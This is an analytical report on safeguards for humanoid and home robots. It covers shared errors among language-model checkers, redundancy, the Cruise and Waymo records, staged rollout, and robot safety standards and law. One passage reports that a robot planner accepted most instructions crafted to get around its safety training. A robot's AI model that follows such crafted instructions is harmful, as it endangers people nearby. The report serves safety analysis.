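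Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because some inputs were hard for several programmers. The same can happen to robot safeguards that share no parts. A camera model trained mostly on standing people may fail to detect someone lying on the floor, and so may a laser scanner mounted higher than that person's body. Testing may not reveal the problem, because whoever writes the tests can overlook the same case.

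*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) says that cost used to limit N-version programming, but language models now write programs cheaply and people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. Whether the versions fail independently depends partly on how similar the models' mistakes are.

### Language models that check each other

Two models' chance of failing together depends on how often each fails (p₁ and p₂) and on the correlation between their failures (ρ). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

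P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the chance that both layers fail by coincidence, and the second is the chance added by shared error. If each layer fails once in 100 times and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the fleet of a million has 1,090 accidents, almost the same number as if the layers shared a tenth of their failures.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. But pairing models from different families made little difference. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

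Using a different family could still help a robot. The models made so many mistakes that many would have coincided by chance even without any correlation. If each layer failed only once in 100 times, chance would account for only 100 accidents, and correlation would account for nearly all the others. There would be about 3,660 accidents at a correlation of 0.36 and about 2,670 at 0.26. Switching families would therefore prevent about a quarter of the accidents but still leave 27 times as many as independent layers would. The correlation may well be different for models that make so few errors.

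Adding more models has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

At the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such case if the judges were independent.

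A robot could require unanimous approval instead of a majority vote. In Kohli's data, the average judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 questions. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Requiring agreement would therefore have cut wrong answers by a factor of about 11, but stopped the process on 68% of questions. The sample included many questions that people disagree about, so a robot's plan checks should do better on ordinary household tasks.

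In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. This suggests that testing safeguards in pairs can underestimate how often a whole group fails, though 17 is a small number and an error in the answer key would also count as a shared failure.

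Newer models may solve some of those problems, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In one dataset, a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated direct relationship gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A robot could ask its models whether a bottle is safe to drink from and, separately, whether it is dangerous. But if both models consistently mistake drain cleaner for water, each model's two answers will be consistent, and the check will miss the error.

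### The case for one simple safeguard

One very good safeguard can be better than two mediocre ones. At the weak end of performance level e, a safety function fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. With monthly testing, its probability of failure on demand is about 0.004%. In the fleet of a million robots, that would leave 37 accidents a year, compared with 100 for two independent layers that each fail one time in 100.

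A single safeguard also needs no software to reconcile it with others. If it is a small fixed program on separate hardware, or a motor too weak to push hard, a malfunctioning main computer can't bypass it.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) provide some support for this view in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make something safe. They would rather remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts so that problems can't spread. In the formula, these changes lower f_danger, so they reduce accidents even if every safeguard fails.

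One safeguard can be enough for a small robot with a narrow job. A slow, light vacuum cleaner doesn't need a language model to review its plans. But the figure of 37 accidents covers only hardware faults, and a working scanner can still miss someone outside its field of view. A humanoid that cooks and hands out medicine also creates hazards unrelated to force or distance, and no simple device covers them all.

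### Safety in the model or in separate modules

Developers can also train the robot's foundation model not to propose dangerous actions, using human feedback, written principles or safety examples in the original training data. The model has context that simple safeguards lack. Training it this way also avoids conflict between the model and an outside filter. In Huang and colleagues' tests, such conflict kept one robot arm from finishing most of its tasks.

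A model's failure rate can change drastically with the wording of an instruction. Ravichandran and colleagues' planner refused nearly all plainly worded harmful instructions but accepted most of those crafted to get around its training. Kim and colleagues object that once such a model makes a bad decision, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out. They add that training data contain few catastrophic accidents, so the model has little chance to learn from the cases that matter most.

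Kim and colleagues argue that separate modules are necessary because a robot has to be safe in three ways. Its movements must stay within physical limits, its decisions must suit the context, and people must be able to predict and trust what it does. The researchers want a guardrail that no command can bypass and that shares no parameters or training objectives with the model. One part would screen plans, and another would restrict movement commands before they reach the motors.

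These parts have to work together. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If a plan check applied the rule "no hot objects near children", the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. Their design responds to the hazard by widening the forbidden region around the child from 0.3 metres to 1.0, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away. It stops or asks for help only if it can't keep that distance.

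Kim and colleagues argue convincingly that no single safeguard covers every hazard, because motion filters lack context and large language models are too slow to stop an arm. But they support this with worked examples rather than an experiment comparing modular robots with others, and "necessary" is too strong for a machine like the vacuum cleaner. It is also hard to make safeguards independent of the models they check. Kim and colleagues concede that guardrails built on foundation models may share training data with those models, and therefore failures. The measurements of shared errors suggest this is a serious problem.

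Safety training and separate modules work well together. If training makes dangerous commands ten times rarer, it prevents as many accidents as adding a layer that misses one in ten of them. The benefits multiply only if the dangerous commands that remain after training are no harder for the modules to catch than the ones it prevents.

### When a safeguard causes an accident

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads before operators understand it. Extra safeguards add parts and interactions. Dulac and colleagues recount one of Perrow's examples, in which a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

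A system with several safeguards may also need a manager, a component that selects which safeguard to rely on. Downer notes that this manager can itself become a single point of failure, since a backup manager would require another manager to choose between the two. In NVIDIA's forklift example, the manager is the decision unit that mutes the onboard sensors.

A new layer is worthwhile only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. In the illustrative fleet, a third layer with unrelated causes of failure prevents 1,070 accidents a year. Suppose the robots are humanoids and the layer also makes each one stop suddenly and needlessly once a year. If 28% of those stops led to a fall or collision, as in Sun and colleagues' simulations, and one in 100 of those falls and collisions hurt somebody, the needless stops would cause 2,800 accidents a year. The layer would prevent more accidents than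 it caused only if each robot stopped needlessly less than once every 2.6 years.

Perrow's objection is therefore much stronger for walking robots than for wheeled ones, at least until walking robots can stop reliably.

People may also respond to a safeguard in ways that cancel its benefit. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could backfire. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons: a single event can defeat all the safeguards, people check less carefully when they expect others to check too, and they take more risks because they feel protected. Norman adds that dedicated workers disable safeguards that get in the way of the job.

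In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force based on Sagan's ideas. As the force grew, security rose at first but then fell, because more guards gave an attacker more chances to recruit one. Less careful guarding made this worse. Feeling protected didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a corrupt guard. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it can't show how large these effects are in practice, because they are built into the model.

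Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards affect one another's performance and says this happens wherever managers assign people to safety-critical tasks. Remote assistance for robots is one such task. A remote agent who believes that a robot will ignore dangerous advice has less reason to study the camera image. A parent who has seen a robot stop for a toddler ten times may leave the two alone together.

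Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's case against redundancy compelling but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because engineers can also make systems simpler. They add that redundancy protects against random breakdowns, whereas many accidents come from design errors. Software often does exactly what its programmers intended, but the intention was wrong, so a backup built to the same requirements would do the same thing.

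### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

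*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the manoeuvre was a safety measure meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. But the car's software had classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. The investigation that Cruise commissioned found no hardware or software failure.

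Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it had begun pulling over within a twentieth of a second, too soon for them to prevent it. Koopman therefore recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that waiting for confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have influenced the decision not to wait.

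The accident supports Perrow's warning, but another safeguard kept it from being worse. The woman's body held the car back and made a front wheel spin, and the software stopped the car because of the loss of traction. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. This check worked because it measured the wheel's movement and didn't depend on recognising a person, but the pullover relied on the same false picture of the scene as the collision software.

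A humanoid could make a similar mistake. Agility's Digit 5 may sit down when someone comes near. That is sensible when the person is a few metres away, but a robot that has just knocked someone over could sit on them. After an unexplained contact, a robot that can stay balanced should hold still until a person or an independent sensor confirms that the space around and beneath it is clear.

### Hazards with only one safeguard

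The table below is an assessment of which safeguards could prevent or reduce the harm from eight hazards. It covers a hypothetical humanoid with all five kinds of safeguard. The humanoid's force limits are built into its body and motor drives, its safety controller is separate from the main computer, and its filter runs on the main computer. "Partly" means the safeguard helps only in some cases.

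| Hazard | Force limits | Detecting people and stopping | Movement filter | Plan check | Fleet measures | Safeguards that can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells the robot to run into someone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| An arm swings into a passer-by | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| An attacker takes over the main computer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| An update breaks the person-detection software, and the arm hits someone | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
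| The robot traps a hand during a handover | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| The robot falls on someone | No | Yes | No | No | No | **1** |
| The robot brings the wrong medicine or offers a knife blade first | No | No | No | Yes | No | **1** |
| The robot spills a hot drink on the person it is serving | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | **None fully** |

Collisions with people are the best-covered hazard, with three or four safeguards that can act whether a user orders the collision or a swinging arm causes it. Protection against the hazards in the last two rows depends mostly on a trained model's judgement. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 has a 2.1% error rate on safety instructions. If a plan check with that error rate were the only protection in a million dangerous situations, it would fail to prevent about 21,000 accidents.

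A second language model would share some of the first one's errors. A barcode check on medicines would be a more independent layer, as would a sheath on a knife or a lid on a cup. Falls are harder to guard against because the hazard is the robot's own weight. Where the work doesn't require legs, a wide wheeled base removes most of the risk of falling.

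## What must be in place before robots are sold widely

A manufacturer has to decide which safeguards to finish before it sells robots in large numbers. Some, such as a wide wheeled base, have to be part of the robot from the start, while a better plan check can be added years later in a software update. Ideally the manufacturer would first test the robot until it had shown that serious accidents were rare enough, but testing for rare accidents takes longer than most manufacturers can wait.

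### What a clean record proves

Suppose accidents happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in n hours is then e^(−λn). With 95% confidence, a clean record rules out every rate at which such a record would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a robot has fewer than one accident per million hours takes three million hours of operation without an accident. If one accident happens in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

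The table applies this rule to Digit's 65,000 hours and to three illustrative records. The last column shows how many accidents each limit would still allow in the earlier example of 38,000 humanoids.

| Record, assuming no accidents | Hours | Highest possible rate per million hours | Accidents a year still possible in 38,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 65,000 | 46 | 3,500 |
| 100 robots for a year | 200,000 | 15 | 1,140 |
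| 1,500 robots for a year | 3 million | 1 | 76 |
| 15,000 robots for a year | 30 million | 0.1 | 8 |

The rule also assumes that future hours will resemble the tested ones, but Digit's will differ in more than the lack of barriers. According to Claims Journal, the previous model was known mainly for stacking plastic bins. Digit 5 will also sort parts and load machines, and it has new legs and can carry 50 pounds instead of 35.

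More testing has limited benefit because many dangers are individually rare. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulations and 10 million miles of road tests. About 37% of the hazards that each arise on average once in 100 million miles would be missing from the recorded data. If there were, say, 1,000 such hazards, the cars would meet an unrecorded one about every 270,000 miles.

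Homes probably have more of these surprises than roads do. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems for collecting failures and learning from them. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but his list of household surprises is hard to dispute.

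### Why an update weakens the evidence

A new software version may behave differently from the one in use when the record was collected. Koopman and Wagner point out that a developer could hardly repeat a full road test before every update. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each and updates them monthly. Each version then runs for about 167,000 hours, which is at best enough to show that the accident rate is below 18 per million hours. The company would need 18,000 robots to reach three million hours in the month before the next update.

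How much of the old evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. A new voice shouldn't affect how the robot brakes, but a new version of the foundation model could affect nearly everything it does. For example, a change to the predictions made by Waymo's cars led some of them to pass stopped school buses. This is a good reason to put the stopping function in a separate safety controller whose program rarely changes. Evidence about that function can then accumulate for years, even if the rest of the software changes every month.

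### How Waymo built its record

Waymo's history shows how long it can take to build a persuasive record. Google started the project in 2009, and the public could ride in its driverless cars in Phoenix from 2020. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, the cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, driverless mileage rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

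Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that drivers typically report to the police. That was encouraging, but human drivers would have had only about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so a million miles was far too few to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of those crashes than human drivers do.

By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The first two rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

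| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three serious crashes is a small sample, but chance can't explain the gap between the fleet and human drivers. A fleet that averaged nine serious crashes over this distance would seldom have three or fewer, and even nine would be 84% below the human figure.

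An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. Researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. A good record in one city therefore doesn't reliably predict the record in another.

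### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's data are of little use for comparing death rates. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) puts the human rate at roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. It also leaves out freeways and combines all its software versions, because splitting the data would make each part too small to analyse.

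Human drivers as a group may be too easy a standard. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that they include drunk drivers and people in 20-year-old cars without modern safety features. A Waymo study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models. This comparison accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers.

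Another standard would be the safety record of professional drivers. A Hunter College report found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replies that a single crash makes up a third of the evidence. In that crash, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of them bumped an empty Waymo. The report also compares New York with the cities where Waymo operates, even though crash rates differ between cities. Serious crashes are about four times as common per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The 1.5 figure is therefore weak, but it is still fair to compare Waymo with professional drivers.

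A fall in total harm can also hide a rise in harm to one group. Koopman imagines American road deaths falling from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every victim a child on a school crossing. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, want developers to avoid shifting risk onto one group. Waymo's figures show no such shift onto pedestrians, whose injury crashes fell by more than the average, but the figures don't separate out children. Crash counts also leave out incidents such as a stalled car blocking a fire engine.

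The evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. That evidence doesn't cover other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. IIHS therefore considers the American data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Robots need a similar count of operating hours from the first sale, because nobody can apply the 3/n rule without it.

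### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the effects of releasing self-driving cars widely at different levels of safety. In their model, releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, in nearly all the short-term conditions tested and all the long-term ones. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the benefit at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

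The argument against waiting for perfect autonomous cars is that people keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime, and that the cars improve more slowly because developers learn less from cars that stay off the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a speaker at a 2016 symposium who cited 35,200 American road deaths in the previous year. If every car had been 10% safer, about 3,500 of those people would have lived.

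Koopman and Wagner object that Kalra and Groves assumed a developer knows exactly how safe its cars are on the day of release. Measured against the human death rate, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 24 billion miles to show it, nearly 90 times Waymo's total. A developer that believed its cars were 10% safer could easily be wrong, and if they were 10% more dangerous, the same release would cause about 3,500 additional deaths a year.

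Another objection is that pedestrians never consented to take part in a road test. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier relays a comparison with medicine, where a company can't avoid the rules for drug trials by arguing that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

Early accidents can also delay the benefits. Koopman expects people to judge robotaxis by individual incidents for years, whatever the averages show. California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips fits this prediction because it followed incidents in which nobody was hurt. A company that releases its cars too early may lose the permission it needs to collect more data.

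The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koopman accepts that an imperfect car may go on the road once its crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers, provided it also meets other conditions, such as not endangering one group more than before. He and Wagner propose that developers do as much testing as is practicable, follow established engineering methods, start with small pilots, and then investigate every incident. They reject the excuse that later updates will fix a careless first version.

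Counting near misses can speed up this process. If a robot has 100 near misses for every injury, thirty thousand hours without a near miss are as informative as three million without an injury. This only works if the ratio stays the same, and it may not, because an event that would be a near miss with an adult may injure a toddler.

### Do the arguments apply to home robots?

Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Koopman as saying he also wants to see autonomy used in humanoids and anything else with AI that can affect the outside world. The case for releasing self-driving cars early applies less easily to humanoids, because it depends on the deaths that human drivers cause now, and people rarely hurt anyone when they fold laundry.

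If 100,000 home robots each worked two hours a day and caused one injury per million hours, they would cause 73 injuries a year. To make homes safer overall, they would have to prevent more than 73 equally serious injuries a year, such as falls from stepladders. Robots that lift patients or help frail people out of bed might prevent that many. If sales of a robot that tidies living rooms were delayed, people would mostly lose convenience.

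The argument about data is stronger, because data collected in warehouses won't include situations such as a toddler on the stairs. But it supports a trial in a few hundred homes much better than it supports mass sale. Consent also works differently than it does with cars. The buyer of a robot accepts some risk, but the buyer's children, visitors and cleaner may not have had a choice. Koopman's side therefore has the better argument for most household robots. The main exception is robots that replace dangerous or exhausting care work.

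### Which safeguards cannot wait

A RAND paper on AI-controlled robots urges policymakers to act before companies have fully deployed the technology, but not every safeguard has to be complete on the first day of sales. Three questions help set the order: whether the manufacturer can add the safeguard after sale, whether its failure could affect many robots at once, and whether the resulting harm can be reversed. The answers below are judgments about a general-purpose home humanoid.

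| Safeguard | Can the manufacturer add it later? | Could it fail in many robots at once? | Is the harm reversible? | When it must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force limits in the body and motors | No | Only through a design flaw | Often not | Before the first sale |
| Safety controller with its own sensors | No | Rarely, if its program seldom changes | Often not | Before the first sale |
| Secure start-up | Seldom, because it needs a trusted key in the hardware | Yes | Often not | Before the first sale |
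| Movement filter | Yes, if the robot has suitable sensors and a fast enough computer | Yes, through an update | Often not | Basic version before the first sale |
| Plan check | Yes | Yes, through an update | Depends on the task | Before the robot may do the task |

Force limits come first because a software update cannot make a heavy arm lighter. A manufacturer can lower the permitted speed in software, but an attacker or a faulty update can raise it again, so the hardware also needs a fixed speed limit.

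A safety controller needs its own wiring and sensors, and its own way to stop the motors. Agility's early attempts with Digit show how hard it is to add one to a finished design.

A robot's first version should include secure start-up and the ability to release updates in stages and reverse them, because every safeguard that arrives by update depends on these features. A manufacturer in a hurry might leave secure start-up until later because it does not stop an arm from hitting someone. But an attacker who controls a robot can block updates that would repair it, as Makris warned about Unitree's machines.

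A movement filter is easier to improve after sale, but robots need one when they are sold because a later update can't undo an injury such as a child losing an eye. The first version can be crude, such as a filter that keeps the robot slow whenever anyone is in the room. Later versions can let the robot move faster as evidence accumulates. The manufacturer still has to install the necessary sensors at the start, since no software update will let a robot detect a crawling baby if its sensors don't cover the floor around its feet.

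Plan checks can be added last, provided robots don't do dangerous tasks until then. A robot that only folds laundry doesn't need to recognise the wrong medicine. Its manufacturer could block it from handling medicines, knives and boiling water, then unlock each task once a check for it had passed its tests. This protects people only if tasks are blocked by default, because a robot that can attempt anything not explicitly forbidden will eventually attempt something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid.

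### From workcell to home

Agility Robotics plans to put its robots in increasingly difficult settings, starting with factories and warehouses, then restricted areas of hospitals and shops where trained employees work, then areas with customers, and finally homes. It expects to need more advanced technology and stronger evidence at each step. Its chief business officer believes "that the path to getting to the home is through industry". This plan also suits the company's business, since it earns its money in industry. But the order makes sense because the company can use each stage to resolve questions that would be dangerous to leave for the next.

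| Stage | People nearby | What the stage can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workcell | Nobody while the robot moves | Falls, broken parts, failed stops | Whether it detects people reliably |
| Trained staff | Adults who know the robot | Missed people, needless stops | Children and crowds |
| Public places | Strangers, with an attendant present | Reactions to children and careless behaviour | Long hours without supervision |
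| Homes | Families, including toddlers and frail people | Rare household accidents | Changes in the home or the software |

Much of the humanoid industry has done things in a different order. Robots were performing among children in Xiangyang and Urumqi while Agility's Digit still worked behind barriers. Agility argues that companies whose robots hit people at such shows have not prioritised safety. It competes with those companies, but the injuries support its criticism.

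The staged route has a weakness at the last step, from workplaces to homes, because safety results from one may not carry over to the other. Waymo's results varied considerably even between cities, and a warehouse differs from a kitchen much more than Phoenix differs from San Francisco. Ten million hours among trained staff might show that a robot rarely falls on a flat floor, but they would not show what it does when a dog runs between its legs.

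Home robots therefore need their own staged rollout. The Beijing cleaning service that sends a human cleaner with each robot is a sensible early stage, because someone who knows the machine can stop it. A manufacturer could next place light robots in the homes of adult volunteers, allow only a few tasks, and count near misses as well as injuries. At two hours a day, 100 homes would produce 73,000 hours of use in a year. If there were no accidents, that would be enough to support an upper limit of about 41 accidents per million hours. Supporting a limit of one per million within a year would take about 4,100 homes, again with no accidents.

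The robot should go back to a smaller group of users after a major update, or when it is given a new task or a new kind of household. The move from adult volunteers to families is the hardest, because testing with adults, however long, doesn't show how the robot behaves around a toddler. During the first hours with young children, an adult needs to be beside the robot with a hand on the stop button.

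## What law and standards require

No law in the European Union, the United States or China requires a manufacturer to introduce its robots into homes in stages. European law sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before sale. American law applies mostly after someone has been hurt, and China has started to write mandatory rules specifically for humanoids. All three leave much of the technical detail to standards, which are written by committees of engineers, companies and officials and are voluntary unless something else makes them binding.

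### How a voluntary standard acquires force

ISO can't enforce its standards, but legislators can build on them. European product laws set broad requirements, such as that moving parts must not injure people, and leave the numerical limits to standards. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the matching legal requirement. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that the product meets the law. Chinese law divides national standards into mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T) and bans the sale of products that fail a mandatory one.

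American workplace law is less direct. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA has no detailed rule for robots, but its inspectors can use a voluntary industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognized and that a remedy existed, so an employer who ignored the standard can be fined.

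A car plant can write a standard into its purchase order, so that the seller is in breach of contract if the robot doesn't meet it. Insurers can charge an employer more, or refuse cover, if nobody has assessed the installation. Neither method works well for a family, because it buys on the manufacturer's terms and its insurer probably doesn't know about the robot.

An injured person's lawyer can cite a standard the manufacturer ignored to show that a safer design was available. Following the standard helps the manufacturer, but in most American states it doesn't settle the case, because a jury may decide that the standard was too weak. It is much easier to argue from a standard that contains figures and tests, and none exists yet for humanoids in homes.

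### What the international standards cover

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years to revise, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The 2025 edition specifies how reliable safety functions must be and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, but does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, excludes industrial use. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, this leaves no suitable standard for a two-legged robot in a warehouse.

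ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It was a committee draft in mid-2026, and national standards bodies still have to vote on a fuller draft, so it can't realistically be published before 2027. DIN's *Robotics* also lists it as a European project, begun in January 2026, so it could later become a harmonised standard.

The ISO standard for balancing robots covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so shops, stations and homes fall outside it. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. The standard would not have covered the humanoid that kicked a girl at the Xiangyang science museum because of where it was, and possibly also because of how the operator controlled it. A planned second part will set rules for installing balancing robots at a particular site.

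The relevant standard for home robots is ISO 13482, whose revision was moving into final approval in May 2026. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). It requires manufacturers to identify hazards and assess risks, including the risk that a robot behaves unpredictably or makes a wrong decision. But it sets no binding criteria and no test methods for the hazards that arise when a person and a robot react to each other. A robot changes what people do, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, if a robot pauses whenever someone approaches, an old man with a walking frame may learn to push past it.

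Lee is right that without a common test method, two laboratories can assess the same robot, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the standard. His complaint that the standard has no enforcement mechanism is weaker, since no ISO standard has one and enforcement is the job of governments. One reason the standard lacks numbers, such as a safe approach speed, is that the committee would have almost no data on toddlers or frail adults to base them on. Lee argues that older people, often the intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Including them would at least show the committee which data it lacks.

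An IEEE study group of more than 60 people looked for gaps in existing standards and asked for new work on how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability, and how they interact with people. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that the group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months, so they would arrive between March 2027 and September 2028. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, although Oitzman had concluded that nobody would be able to deploy them in volume before 2027. They could do this because in most places robots can be sold before standards for them exist.

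### European Union: requirements before sale

Five dates matter to someone selling a robot in the EU.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited security flaws (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements for machinery |

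The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and contains several rules for autonomous machines. An autonomous mobile machine must either stay in a closed-off zone or be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it. A power cut or a lost network connection must not lead to a dangerous situation, a requirement that is hard for a walking robot to meet. Remote supervisors may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. This rule is close to the restricted remote stop that would limit what an intruder could do to a fleet.

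The regulation also covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that develops through machine learning. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and store data on their safety decisions for a year.

For most machines, the manufacturer itself assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as recognising a person and stopping the robot, a notified body must also take part in the assessment before sale. A notified body is an independent testing organisation approved by an EU member state.

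How many robots this rule covers depends on the meaning of "self-evolving." A person detector is usually trained before the robot ships and then stays fixed until the next update. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, most person detectors will not need outside assessment. That would be a poor result, because a fixed model can miss a crawling child just as a learning one can. A broader reading that includes fixed models fits the rule's purpose better, but manufacturers have an interest in the narrower one.

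A home robot might fall entirely outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. Nearly every home robot contains a radio. A robot vacuum cleaner easily fits the exclusion, and the manufacturer of a humanoid that folds laundry but can also lift a person could try to claim it too, though the fit is poor. If that argument succeeded, the humanoid would have to meet the general safety objectives of the radio equipment law, which include no comparable requirements on detecting people.

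### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. For AI built into products, these requirements were originally due to apply in August 2027. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules.

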